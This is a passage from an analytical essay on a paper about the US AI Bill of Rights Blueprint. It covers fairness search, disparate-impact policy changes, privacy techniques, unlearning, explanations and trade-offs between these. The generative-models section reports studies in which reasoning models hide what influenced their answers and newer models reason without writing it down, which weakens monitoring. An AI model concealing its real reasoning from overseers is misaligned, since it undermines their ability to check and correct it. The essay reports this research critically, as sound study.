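This works only if the models make different predictions for some people. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) distinguishes this predictive multiplicity from procedural multiplicity, where models work differently internally but can make the same predictions, in which case swapping one for another would not change anyone's outcome.

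A firm also needs to know when it has searched enough, since a critic can always say that the next model might have been fairer. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) treats this as an optimal stopping problem, in which the firm keeps training models as long as the expected reduction in disparity justifies another one. If each training run is an independent draw from the same process, the chance that the next model has a lower disparity than all n earlier ones is 1/(n + 1), or 1% after 99 runs. This calculation does not cover what the firm might find with different data or a different kind of model.

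None of this helps the individual much. *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) describes a common objection that using a single model is arbitrary towards people whom an equally good model would have treated better. In the hiring example, there are about 2.7 million ways to choose 12 people from the 24 who are qualified, and about 200,000 of them split the places six, two, two and two among the groups. Choosing a model for its low disparity gives the company a reason to prefer some of these outcomes, but a qualified person who is rejected has no better explanation than before.

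### Federal policy since April 2025

By late 2024, several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for less discriminatory alternatives. The federal government has since reversed its position. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told all agencies to give its enforcement low priority. Several then changed their own rules:

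- The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds in December 2025, in *Rescinding Portions of Department of Justice Title VI Regulations* (2025). The Department of Transportation has done the same.
- The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau decided in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the main federal law against discrimination in lending does not authorise disparate-impact claims. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.
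- The Education Department dropped the standard for schools in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Health and Human Services also eliminated it in a 2026 rule, according to KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission has stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

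In June 2026, the Justice Department announced an opinion that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the commission has asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines.

The disparate-impact doctrine survives in several places. The June opinion does not amend the employment statute or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). In 2015, the Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims in housing. Two organisations sued over the lending rule on 29 October 2026, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026), a press release from a group that represents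 them.

The dispute is partly about what the doctrine makes employers do. Trump argued in his order that it all but forces them to consider race and balance their workforces to avoid being sued. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC until 2025, replies in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and leaves employers free to use truly job-related requirements. The Blueprint's advice doesn't fit neatly with either position, because a developer who picks the model with the least adverse impact uses data on race to choose it, even if the model itself never uses race.

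Less discriminatory algorithms may therefore matter more in court. In the Justice Department's view, a person who brings a claim must identify an alternative that is equally effective and produces fewer unequal outcomes. But the employer or its supplier usually holds the data and the rejected models, so a job applicant would struggle to find that alternative without a court order.

### Membership inference and federated learning

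A developer who has collected personal data can also reveal it by accident. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's record tries to find out whether it was in a model's training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about it. If the model was trained only on HIV patients' records, confirming that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Oesterling and colleagues conflate this attack with the recovery of training data, but a membership attacker already has the record and learns only whether the developer used it.

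Oesterling and colleagues recommend federated learning when data is stored in many places, such as phones or hospitals. A central server sends out a model, each participant trains it on local data and returns only the changes to the model, and the server averages these changes. They say that this keeps personal data "private and secure", which is too strong, because the changes depend on the data and can reveal information about it.

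Suppose a simple model predicts loan default from income, measured in thousands of dollars. One customer's contribution to the update of the income weight is the prediction error times her income, and her contribution to the update of the constant term is the error alone. If these are 10.4 and 0.2, anyone who sees both can divide the first by the second and learn that her income is $52,000. Averaging over many customers hides more, but in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed images and text from the updates of much larger networks. Developers can reduce the risk by adding noise to the updates or by encrypting them so that the server sees only the total.

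### Differential privacy

Differential privacy sets a limit on such leaks. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Ignoring δ, the result can multiply an attacker's odds that the person was in the data by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the multiplier is about 2.7, so an attacker who was 50% sure can become at most 73% sure. With ε = 8, it is about 2,981, and the same attacker could become 99.97% sure. Even an attacker who was only 1% sure could reach 97%, compared with 2.7% when ε = 1. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much less well, but a company that advertises "differential privacy" with ε = 8 is offering a very weak formal guarantee.

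The usual method for neural networks is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). It repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, calculate the gradient, which is the change to the model that would most quickly reduce the error on that example.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed limit C to length C, so that no example has too much influence.
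4. Add the gradients together, then add random noise in proportion to C.
5. Divide by the batch size, update the model, and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

The first privacy gap Oesterling and colleagues identify is that differentially private training makes models less accurate. They say the loss grows with the size of the model and the number of training steps. It was still large in 2025, when Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2. VaultGemma scored about 11% on a trivia test, against about 40% for an ordinary Google model of similar size. Google judged that private training produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

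VaultGemma's guarantee also covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), not a person. If a person's details appear in five sequences, their ε is up to 10. Oesterling and colleagues want developers to publish the privacy leakage, but the number means little unless the developer also states the unit it protects, such as a sequence or a person.

### Unlearning

The White House office wanted people who withdraw consent to have their data removed from models as well as from databases, as far as the law permits. Exact unlearning produces a model with the same statistical properties as one never trained on the data. Retraining from scratch achieves this, but other methods require less computation. For example, a developer can split the data into ten parts, train a separate model on each and combine their outputs, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of the ten.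 However, each model is then trained on less data. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model to behave roughly as if it had never been trained on the data. This requires much less computation but is much harder to verify.

The second privacy gap is that unlearning methods have guarantees for only a few kinds of model, which often exclude large neural networks. Koloskova and colleagues narrowed this gap in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025). Their method briefly retrains a network on the remaining data while adding noise, and the proof doesn't require the network to have a convenient mathematical form. They tested it on image classifiers, which are far smaller than today's language models.

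In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues tested methods meant to remove material from language models without harming their other abilities. On average, the models kept 21% of the material. After they compressed the models by storing each number in four bits, a routine way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%. The methods had apparently changed the models so slightly that rounding the numbers reversed much of the change. A company that uses these methods to honour a deletion request may therefore be leaving much of the data hidden in the model.

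### Memorized text

The third gap Oesterling and colleagues identify is that nobody fully understands when and why models reproduce their training data. Researchers now have a better idea of how much models can store. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues estimated that GPT-style models hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, or roughly 450 megabytes for a billion parameters. Once the training data exceeds that capacity, a model has less room for each example and relies more on general patterns.

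However, an average doesn't predict which texts a model will memorize. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper and colleagues gave models short passages from books and calculated how likely they were to reproduce the text that followed word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B would do so at least half the time for 42% of the first Harry Potter book, compared with 4.4% for a Meta model of similar size from 2023. Llama 3.1 had memorized almost nothing of some less famous books.

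Models are more likely to memorize repeated text, so a phone number that appears online once is probably safer than a popular novel that appears in many copies. Someone whose leaked details have spread across many sites does not have this protection. Private training helps, and Google found no detectable memorization in VaultGemma, which was trained this way, when it prompted the model with passages from its training data.

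### Demands that no privacy method meets

Differential privacy, federated learning and unlearning all apply after an organisation has decided to use personal data. Much of the Blueprint's privacy principle is about whether the organisation should collect the data at all. The White House office wanted narrow goals for collection, deadlines for deletion, and consent that expires when the use changes. It also wanted people to be able to refuse without suffering for it, as far as possible, and opposed continuous surveillance in workplaces, schools and housing where it is likely to limit people's rights or opportunities.

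Oesterling and colleagues repeat several of these demands and give sensible advice on clear consent requests, but they offer no way to carry out the limits on surveillance. There may be no technical way to do so. In one of the Blueprint's cases, a public housing authority put facial recognition at building entrances and sent video to the police. Even if the authority trained that system with differential privacy at ε = 1 and deleted residents' photographs from the training data on request, the cameras would still record residents every time they came home.

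## Explanations, and where the principles conflict

If those cameras failed to recognise a resident and the door stayed locked, the Blueprint's fourth principle would have the housing authority tell her that software made the decision, and why. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy wanted explanations to be technically valid, useful to the person affected and to the staff who operate the system, and matched to the level of risk. It wanted people to get an explanation even when software is only one input to a decision.

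Oesterling and colleagues observe that the principle doesn't prescribe a method. Its main text doesn't, but the technical companion comes close to prescribing one for high-stakes settings such as criminal justice. In those settings, the office asked developers to use only fully transparent models, so that someone can explain the system's whole behaviour in advance. Oesterling and colleagues don't mention this request, although it is directly relevant to the choice they later describe.

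### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a short list of rules or a formula with a few weights. Suppose a lender approves a loan if

income − ½ × debt ≥ $50,000

An applicant with an income of $60,000 and debts of $40,000 scores $40,000, so the lender turns her down, and the rule itself serves as the explanation for the decision.

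If the lender uses a complex model instead, a developer can build a post hoc explanation, which approximates how the model reached its output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the decision. Under the rule above, the decision would have changed if the applicant had $10,000 more income or $20,000 less debt.

A feature importance explanation rates how much each input mattered, and many methods do this by comparing the applicant with someone else. If that person earns $70,000 and owes $20,000, the applicant's score is $20,000 lower, and income and debt each account for half of the gap. If the person earns $90,000 and owes $40,000, income accounts for the whole gap. Both explanations are arithmetically correct, but the second attributes none of the gap to debt, even though paying off half her debt would get her the loan.

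Oesterling and colleagues want developers to report how sensitive such advice is. In their example, an applicant should raise her income by $10,000–15,000, "not more or less". The rule above has no upper limit. If a complex model did reject applicants for raising their income by $16,000, the applicant would need to know, but the lender would do better to fix the model.

Oesterling and colleagues first write that simple models "may not be as accurate" as complex ones, and later that they "are not as accurate". The later claim is too strong. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that simple models often do about as well when the data consists of well-defined inputs such as income, age and previous convictions. Neural networks have a clearer advantage with images and text. The paper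 cites her article only to support the point that post hoc explanations can be inaccurate.

Most lending and bail decisions use the kind of data Rudin described, so a developer can train both a simple model and a complex one and compare their accuracy. If they are equally accurate, there seems to be little reason to accept an approximate explanation of the complex one.

### Testing faithfulness

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Counterfactuals are fairly easy to test because the lender can enter an income of $70,000 with the same debt and see whether the model approves the loan. Feature importance is harder to test because nobody has a list of the true reasons to compare it with. Developers test it indirectly, for example by changing the inputs that supposedly mattered most and checking whether the output changes much.

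These tests work poorly when inputs are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that an explanation can predict all of a model's decisions and still name the wrong input. If two inputs always match and the model uses only one of them, an explanation that uses only the other will always predict correctly. To find out which input the model uses, a tester has to invent people for whom the two differ. No such people appear in the data, so the model's behaviour on them may not resemble its behaviour on real applicants.

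Oesterling and colleagues list faithfulness as a research gap and add that explanation methods rarely come with an estimate of how unfaithful they might be. They also point out that a faithful explanation can be useless. For example, a doctor learns nothing from software that highlights every pixel of an X-ray, even if every pixel mattered.

### Generative models

A model that writes text has no short list of inputs to score, so researchers use other methods:

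- Data attribution estimates which training examples most influenced an output. It is expensive for models with trillions of words of training data.
- Mechanistic interpretability traces behaviour to particular parts of a network. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that reads out the concepts a language model represents partway through its calculations, though they present the results as preliminary.
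- Concept-based explanation describes a model's internal representation in terms people understand. SpLiCE, a 2024 method by Bhalla, Oesterling and others, does this for CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same mathematical space. It expresses an image as a short weighted list of words, such as "dog", "beach" and "sunset". The list is an approximation and leaves out some of what CLIP represents.

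People can also ask a language model to write out its reasoning. Of these methods, only this one produces something a loan applicant could read without help, but Oesterling and colleagues warn that the stated reasoning may not match what happens inside the model. Later tests support the warning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time.

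Newer models may be harder to check this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason his team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to understand networks completely and towards tools that help with safety now, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. He doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar shift in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

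Explanations therefore still can't be relied on to show how a model reached its output, and the mismatch may be growing for the reasoning that models state themselves. A benefits agency that copies a chatbot's reasons into a refusal letter can't assume that they are the real ones.

### Discrimination protections and privacy

Oesterling and colleagues devote a page to conflicts between the principles. The first is that a developer who wants to compare error rates by race needs to know people's race, while the privacy principle calls for collecting as little data as possible. This conflict is manageable because data for testing can count as strictly necessary, and developers can keep it separate from the data the system uses.

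Deletion is a less obvious problem. If most of the people who withdraw their data belong to one group, the model may become unfair to those who remain. Here the evidence comes from an earlier study by two of the same authors. Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Machine Unlearning*, trained simple models on three datasets, covering criminal reoffending, income, and high school students. They deleted up to 20% of the training data at random, and in separate tests up to 10% from the racial minority alone. They measured unfairness as the average of two gaps between groups, in the rates of true and false positives. (The hiring software in the earlier example, with gaps of zero and 31 points between groups A and B, would score about 16 points.)

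Oesterling, Ma and colleagues also showed why ordinary unlearning methods cannot simply be added to a model trained for fairness. Those methods assume that each person contributes a separate term to the training objective, which the developer can subtract. But a fairness penalty compares people across groups. In a dataset with 200 people in one group and 800 in the other, deleting one person from the smaller group can affect up to 800 comparisons. They developed a correction that came close to the results of retraining with the fairness penalty and was 2 to 20 times faster.

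Deletions from a minority didn't always make a model less fair. On the income data, ordinary unlearning methods produced fairer models after such deletions, possibly because the deleted records were unusual. But the minority made up only about 10% of that dataset, so the largest deletion removed nearly all of it and badly damaged the model. The study also raises the possibility of a spiral in which a model gets worse for a group, more people in that group withdraw their data, and the model gets worse again.

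The 2024 paper does not mention that differentially private training can widen gaps between groups, another conflict that Oesterling, Ma and colleagues had mentioned. This training caps each example's influence, which tends to limit learning most for small groups because the model often has more left to learn from their examples.

### Simplicity and equity

Explanations can expose discrimination, but Oesterling and colleagues warn that making a model simple enough to explain may also make it less fair. They cite *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), in which Kleinberg and Mullainathan define a simple rule as one that puts distinguishable people into the same category and gives them all the category's average score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that group membership has no effect on true merit, but that fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the characteristics that earn high scores.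 They prove that for any such rule, some more complex rule selects both better candidates and more people from the disadvantaged group.

The paper's example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose 200 people with identical grades apply for 40 places, 100 from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Of these, 60 advantaged and 20 disadvantaged applicants have written strong essays.

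| Admission rule | Strong essays among the 40 admitted | Disadvantaged students among the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore essays and hold a lottery | 16 | 20 |
| Hold a lottery among all strong essays | 40 | 10 |
| Admit disadvantaged applicants with strong essays, then hold a lottery | About 27 | About 29 |

The lottery figures are averages. The last rule improves on the plain lottery in both numbers, as the theorem leads us to expect, but it does so by treating the groups differently, which the Blueprint discourages and which may be illegal. Reading everyone's essays halves the number of disadvantaged students. In this example, no rule that ignores group membership can improve both numbers, so the theorem is less useful to developers in practice than the paper implies.

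Kleinberg and Mullainathan also prove that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. Once the college stops reading essays, it can raise the expected quality of its intake by favouring the advantaged group, whose essays are strong 60% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. If it reads the essays, group membership adds no information. Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment which found that racial gaps in callbacks grew after laws stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

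They caution that their results depend on one definition of simplicity, and that simplicity is only one way to make a model interpretable. A post hoc explanation avoids this problem because it doesn't simplify the model, but it is approximate.

### Explanations that leak information

Oesterling and colleagues state, without citing any studies, that explanations help attackers reconstruct a model and recover training data. There is plenty of evidence for this, but reconstructing a model and recovering its training data are separate risks.

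Copying a model is the easier attack, though it threatens the lender's trade secrets more than anyone's privacy. If the lender tells the applicant both of her counterfactuals, she knows that an income of $70,000 with debts of $40,000 would just qualify, and so would $60,000 with $20,000. Anyone who guesses that the rule is a straight line can recover it by drawing a line through those two points. More complex models can also be copied quickly. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) used explanations that show how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. They needed ten of these to build a 95% accurate copy of an image classifier, compared with 1,000 queries when they could see only the classifier's answers.

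Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, found that explanations can help an attacker with membership inference, because importance scores tend to vary less from one input to another when the person's record was in the training data. This difference disappeared when there were few inputs, so the two-input loan rule would probably reveal little. Explanations that justify a decision by showing influential training records were a much greater privacy risk. Shokri and colleagues could reconstruct almost all of some datasets from them, and the records of minorities were at particular risk. Data attribution for generative models raises a similar concern if the public can see the examples.

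Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks and found no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works. Turning explanations off may not help, since an attacker can sometimes build one from the model's predictions. Some of the attacks they reviewed reconstruct a person's private details from an explanation written for that person. A lender should therefore protect an explanation letter as carefully as the application.

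### Deletions that invalidate advice

Suppose the applicant raises her income to $70,000 as advised. Meanwhile other customers have their data deleted, the lender retrains its model, and the weight on debt rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Her score is now $48,000, and the lender turns her down again.

Oesterling and colleagues mention this problem, again without a citation. Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, report that deleting as few as two people's records can invalidate up to 95% of a model's earlier advice. In their main results, it took about five deletions for linear models and nine for a type of neural network. These are worst cases, because the researchers searched for the most damaging records to delete. Random deletions did far less harm, and real requests are probably closer to random.

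Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps*, proposed one remedy, a way to generate advice that remains valid after deletions. Lakkaraju also co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the missing citation is puzzling. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year, which requires no new algorithm and would cover ordinary model updates too.

### Explanations and trust

The last conflict is between explanations and human alternatives. Oesterling and colleagues write that explanations, even misleading ones, can increase trust "by a factor of almost 10", which could discourage people from asking for a human. The figure comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani, who built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants were too risky to release on bail. They showed 41 law students either the model's own rules or one of three explanations, and asked whether they trusted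 the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Did it mention race and gender? | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | 9.1% |
| Explanation that also cited past jail terms and missed court dates | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation that cited none of these | No | 70% |
| Explanation that cited past jail terms and missed court dates | No | 88% |

The "factor of almost 10" compares the last row with the first, the baseline, in which people saw the model itself. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when people get an explanation instead of none. It shows that hiding a model's use of race and gender makes people trust it, while an explanation that revealed this left trust almost unchanged. Each condition had only about ten people, and they were judging whether a court should adopt a tool, not deciding whether to appeal to a human.

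The paper cites Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, for the claim that explanations often inflate trust. They asked people to identify offensive tweets with the help of software, and analysed 286 responses. Explanations never raised the trust people reported, and for the most accurate software they lowered it. But when that software made a mistake, people who saw a faithful explanation switched from a right answer to its wrong one in 36% of possible cases, compared with 6% for those who saw no explanation. The software made very few mistakes, so these percentages are rough.

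Explanations could plausibly make people less likely to ask for a human, but neither study tested this. There is better evidence that a misleading explanation can hide a good reason to ask for one.

### Testing, disclosure and choice

Oesterling and colleagues recommend testing systems for these conflicts, reporting the results and trade-offs openly, and letting users decide whether to use the system, leave, or request a human. This is worth doing because people can't object to a trade-off they don't know about. But reporting a trade-off doesn't establish which principle should take priority. A lender could honestly report accepting a large loss of fairness for a small gain in privacy, or the reverse.

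A bail defendant, like the applicant for public housing, can't choose the software that assesses him, and a loan applicant may find that other lenders use the same model. Even a free choice wouldn't settle conflicts between people, because one person's choice can harm someone else. Deleting one customer's data can invalidate the advice given to another, and an explanation given to one applicant can reveal someone else's record.

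The Blueprint contains a partial answer to conflicts between its principles that the paper doesn't use. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy described the principles as "an overlapping set of backstops" and wanted protections to be proportionate to the harm at stake, which gives developers a basis for ranking them. Wrongful detention is serious enough to justify a transparent model, the collection of data on race for testing, and a judge who makes the decision, while a film recommender needs much less.

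Proportionality still requires someone to decide whether a leaked diagnosis is worse than a wrongly refused loan, and the developer has a stake in the answer. An outside body with authority over the developer would be better placed to decide, but the Blueprint could not create one. The safeguards also protect against each other's failures less than they seem to. If a misleading explanation convinces an applicant that her refusal was fair, she has no reason to ask for a human to review it, so the explanation and the human fallback both fail.
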